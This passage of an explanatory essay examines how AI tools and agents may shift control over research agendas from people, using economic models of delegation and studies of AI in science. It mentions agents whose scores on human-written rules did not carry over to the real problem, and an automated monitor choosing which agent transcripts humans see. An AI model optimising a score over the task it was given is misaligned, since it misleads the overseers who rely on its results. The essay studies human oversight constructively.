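| Only the adviser | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | The adviser's recommendation |
| Neither | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | Nothing, so no project goes ahead |

The director signs off every project, but the recommendation decides 81% of cases. She follows it because the adviser's interests overlap with hers. If a is the probability that the recommended project is also the best one for her, her chance of getting the best project is

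E + (1 − E) × e × a

With a = 0.6, this is about 59%. If an adviser with no preferences ranked projects by a criterion that exactly matched what she wanted, a would rise to 1 and her chance to 91%. This large gain is the best argument from this model for a system without goals.

The improvement depends on the criterion, though. If a program ranks projects by information gain, and its top choice is the project the hospital needs most in only 60% of cases, the director is back at 59%. The formula gives the same result whether the mismatch comes from an adviser's self-interest or a badly chosen criterion.

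#### Why a better adviser may encourage drift

Aghion and Tirole also let the principal choose how much effort to put into becoming informed. Being informed raises her chance of getting the best project by 1 − e × a. The gain is 0.46 when a is 0.6 but only 0.10 when a is 1, so a more trustworthy adviser gives her less reason to study the projects herself.

Suppose the effort she needs for each further increase in E is proportional to E. Going from a = 0.6 to a = 1 would then lower her chance of being informed from 10% to about 2%, and the recommendation would decide 88% of cases. She would get the best project about 90% of the time with less work, so she would be right to make the change.

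The harm comes later, if the hospital's needs change and the criterion no longer fits them. Over ten decisions, a director who is informed 10% of the time has a 65% chance of judging at least one project for herself. If she is informed 2% of the time, the chance is about 18%, so she may take much longer to notice that the criterion no longer fits.

### The power to write the proposal

Even a well-informed person can lose control if someone else decides what she votes on. In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled a system in which an official proposes a public budget and voters can only accept it or keep a fixed fallback.

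Suppose a funder wants genetics to receive 30% of her budget. It now receives 10%, and she prefers whichever share is closer to 30%, so she will accept any proposal between 10% and 50%. A proposer who wants as much genetics research as possible can offer 49%. She accepts, because 49% is 19 points from her ideal and the present share is 20 points away. She is hardly better off than before, even though she could have vetoed the proposal and made a sensible choice.

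The worse the fallback is for the funder, the more power the proposer has. She would accept 59% for genetics if it now received nothing, but would reject anything above 32% if it already received 28%.

If the proposer is a program with no preferences, nobody is aiming for 49%, but the program still has to propose some number. Suppose every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The funder accepts 40% of the proposals, and these are on average 10 points from her ideal. She rejects the rest and stays 20 points away. Her average distance from her ideal is therefore 16 points, only slightly better than the 19 points she gets from the proposer who favours genetics.

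The difference between the advisers becomes much larger if the funder can ask again, provided the disinterested adviser's proposals cover the whole range. If she chose from ten of its random proposals, she would end up about 4.5 points from her ideal on average. Ten proposals from the genetics enthusiast would all be 49% or close to it. She could do better still by writing "30%" herself, if the procedure allows it and she knows what she wants.

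A program without preferences can also serve someone else's. If its designers set it to propose 49%, they have the proposer's power. They could have a similar effect less openly by choosing the ranking criterion, the mix of training queries or the definition of harm.

### AI and the range of research topics

The largest body of evidence on AI and research agendas looks most like drift. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), since accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and checked its results against experts' labels. The model identified about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total.

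The researchers then represented each paper as a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They compared how wide an area batches of AI papers and batches of other papers covered. The median area was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and the difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that AI research produces fewer connected lines of work.

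Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Each scientist therefore had good reason to adopt AI, even if the result was a narrower field.

Hao and colleagues examined why AI is used more in some topics than in others. Funding priorities and a topic's original impact explained almost none of the difference, while the availability of data seemed to matter a great deal. If so, the people who decided years ago which data to collect have influenced what scientists study now, probably without meaning to. Most of the AI in the study was conventional machine learning, which analyses data and does not suggest research questions. Research that used AI therefore covered a narrower range of topics even though people chose the questions.

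The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, and does not measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. Laboratories with plenty of data may prefer both AI and popular topics, and Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish that AI caused the difference. They also found that individual lines of work were not narrower, since an AI paper and the papers citing it covered 3.46% more ground than a comparable group without AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls AI's net effect on scientific creativity theoretically ambiguous, because AI may improve searches close to existing knowledge while discouraging those further away.

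Scientist AI could push research towards or away from fields with plenty of data. A hospital that preferred questions with confident answers would move towards those fields. Ranking questions by expected information gain would favour uncertain ones, which often have little data, but only if somebody had put them on the list.

### Ideas that look good on paper

A person who approves research proposals can control the agenda only if she can recognise the good ones. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well judgements of ideas on paper match the results of carrying them out. They recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing and gave each a randomly assigned idea to carry out, without revealing where it came from. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24.

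Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Reviewers who did not know the source then scored the projects from 1 to 10. The table compares these scores with those reviewers gave the same ideas as written proposals in an earlier study.

| Measure | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
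| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on every measure. After people tried both, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more, and they finished behind on every measure. The experiment shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that they were worse, because the final differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts once.

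A funder choosing from the written ideas would probably have funded mostly AI ideas and gained nothing by it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models may well have better ideas. But the scores given to written ideas mostly predicted poorly how the ideas would score after the work was done, which is a problem for human reviewers too. A calibrated Predictor might help, because "this method will be more accurate than the existing one" is a factual statement that it could evaluate.

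Using an AI system as the reviewer could introduce a different bias. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI-written paper reviews focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. If a laboratory let such a system draw up its shortlist, its staff might see many sound proposals but few novel ones.

### How readily people follow suggestions

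In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants business tasks and let some of them use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results on the tasks it was good at. On a task chosen because AI would handle it badly, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Many evidently relied on GPT-4 even though they were free to ignore it.

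In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested suggestions at an earlier stage of the work. About 300 people wrote very short stories, either alone, with the option of getting one idea from a language model, or with the option of getting up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to each other. Because the assignment was random, the experiment shows that the suggestions caused the similarity. Hao and colleagues could not establish such a causal link for science. The experiment did not test whether suggestions affect research questions in the same way.

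Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, are less likely than experienced ones to let it act freely. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Users may be learning when to trust the agent, or those who trusted it from the start may be the ones who kept using it.

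People may also become less able to question suggestions over time. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) summarises an essay from SAIR, a research foundation that the mathematician Terence Tao helped to start. The essay raises the concern that AI will eliminate the entry-level work in which scientists develop the intuition to check and direct it. Hao and colleagues' data are consistent with this concern, since teams on AI papers had 1.99 junior scientists on average, compared with 2.89 on other papers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, fewer trained scientists would mean a lower E for the next generation of directors.

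### Who chooses the question in current systems

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, begins with a research goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. Its software agents then propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. The scientist chooses the problem, but the system strongly influences which approaches she considers.

Anthropic's roundup describes a particle physics result in which people and machines divided the work similarly. Physicists chose what to investigate. They suspected that a quantity long assumed to be zero was not zero under special conditions, and worked out small cases by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro then simplified their expressions and conjectured a new general formula, which another version of the model proved after about 12 hours.

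In other experiments, software also chose the next step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so the agents had done better on the score than on the problem itself.

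*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes Albert, a test system the agency built. One agent writes hypotheses, and another, called the Director, picks which to test next and decides when to stop. ARIA's staff created five virtual worlds, each with about five invented scientific laws, and asked Albert to discover the laws. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five in the chemistry world, but no more than three in ecology, physics or genetics. The Director could decide how to investigate a world, but not which world was most worth investigating.

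| System | Who chose the problem | Who or what chose the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI co-scientist | A scientist | A scientist, from ideas the system ranked |
| GPT-5.2 in particle physics | Physicists | Physicists, until the model conjectured the formula |
| Anthropic's supervision experiment | Researchers | AI agents |
| ARIA's Albert | ARIA's staff | The Director agent |

#### What the companies measure

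AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI and Anthropic both draw on Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, the first of which is deciding what to work on. Epoch AI also proposes a 0-to-5 scale for how far AI has automated each task, and acknowledges that the ratings are quite subjective.

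OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that "people still set our research priorities". OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced into Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This is weak evidence about who sets priorities, because it measures how much text the agents wrote. One sentence can redirect a project that takes a million words of code, so agents could influence many priorities while writing little about them.

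OpenAI also found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This shows that people corrected work in progress, but not who thought of the task. OpenAI made these measurements itself and calls them preliminary.

Anthropic's index uses the 0-to-5 scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" is level 4, at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level request that somebody still has to make, and a person supervises and approves the result. At level 5, AI would also identify the problem. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that Anthropic found none of the measured work fully autonomous.

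The index could therefore rise from 26% to 100% at level 4 while people still chose every problem. It could also rise very little when people lost control of the agenda. If choosing projects made up 3% of the work, AI could take over all the choosing and raise the index by only 3 points. To show who sets the agenda, Anthropic would have to publish the rating for choosing projects separately and record who first suggested each project.

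Another of Anthropic's tests is more relevant to who chooses the direction of research. The company took 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher had followed an unproductive path, and showed models only the work up to that point. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the person or the model had proposed the better next step. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and that of the newer Mythos Preview in 64%. Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, so this does not show that the models have better judgement in general. But if their suggestions keep improving, researchers will have less reason to check them.

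Software also selects much of what people at Anthropic look at. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August. A monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a person. Human reviewers depend on the monitor to choose those 50 cases, however carefully they judge them.

### Keeping the choice with people

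A simple remedy is for scientists to write down their own questions before they see the system's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested a similar idea in 2021 with 199 people who had to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company selling to laboratories might be tempted to leave them out. The meal task also had right answers, which a choice of research questions usually lacks.

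Stating the ranking criterion mainly helps prevent a transfer of control. If the hospital's list were labeled "ranked by expected information about genetic causes", a doctor who cared about air pollution could see why her question came last, and object. But a stated criterion can still be a bad one. Anthropic's supervision experiment had explicit scoring rules, yet the agents' success under them did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

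Showing the rejected options gives people more to choose from. In the budget example, the funder ended up 16 points from her ideal with one proposal and about 4.5 points away with ten. That result depends on the proposals being spread over the whole range, which may be too optimistic. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories by writers who could get up to five ideas were still more alike than stories by people working alone, so several suggestions from one source may add less variety than their number implies.

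A record of past rejections could reveal patterns that no single list would. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that scientists choose which experiments to pursue while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. If the record also included experiments nobody ran, a hospital could discover that its system had ranked pollution studies just below the cut-off for ten years. The paper is a review article and does not test whether scientists would use such a record.

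The hospital could also reserve part of its budget for questions that the system did not suggest. Suppose it runs 40 studies a year and keeps four for questions that staff wrote without the system's help. If each of the four had a 5% chance of finding something important that the system's lists had missed, the chance of at least one such finding in ten years would be 87%. In exchange, the hospital would give up a tenth of the studies that the system ranked highest. Funders already award some money outside their ordinary rankings. The Health Research Council of New Zealand, for example, has used a lottery to choose among eligible applications for its Explorer Grants. That shows the approach is practical, but not that it would find what an AI system misses.

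The reserve would work best if staff wrote their questions before they saw the rankings, because otherwise they might fill it with variations on the system's ideas. A funder could test the combination by randomly assigning half of a group of laboratories to write their questions first and keep a reserve, and the other half to start from the system's list. The funder would record who first proposed each study, and reviewers who did not know the source could score the results, as in the experiment by Si and colleagues. That experiment took about 100 hours of work per idea, but a trial of whole research agendas would take years. By then, the laboratories that started from the system's list might have lost some of the people who would have asked different questions.
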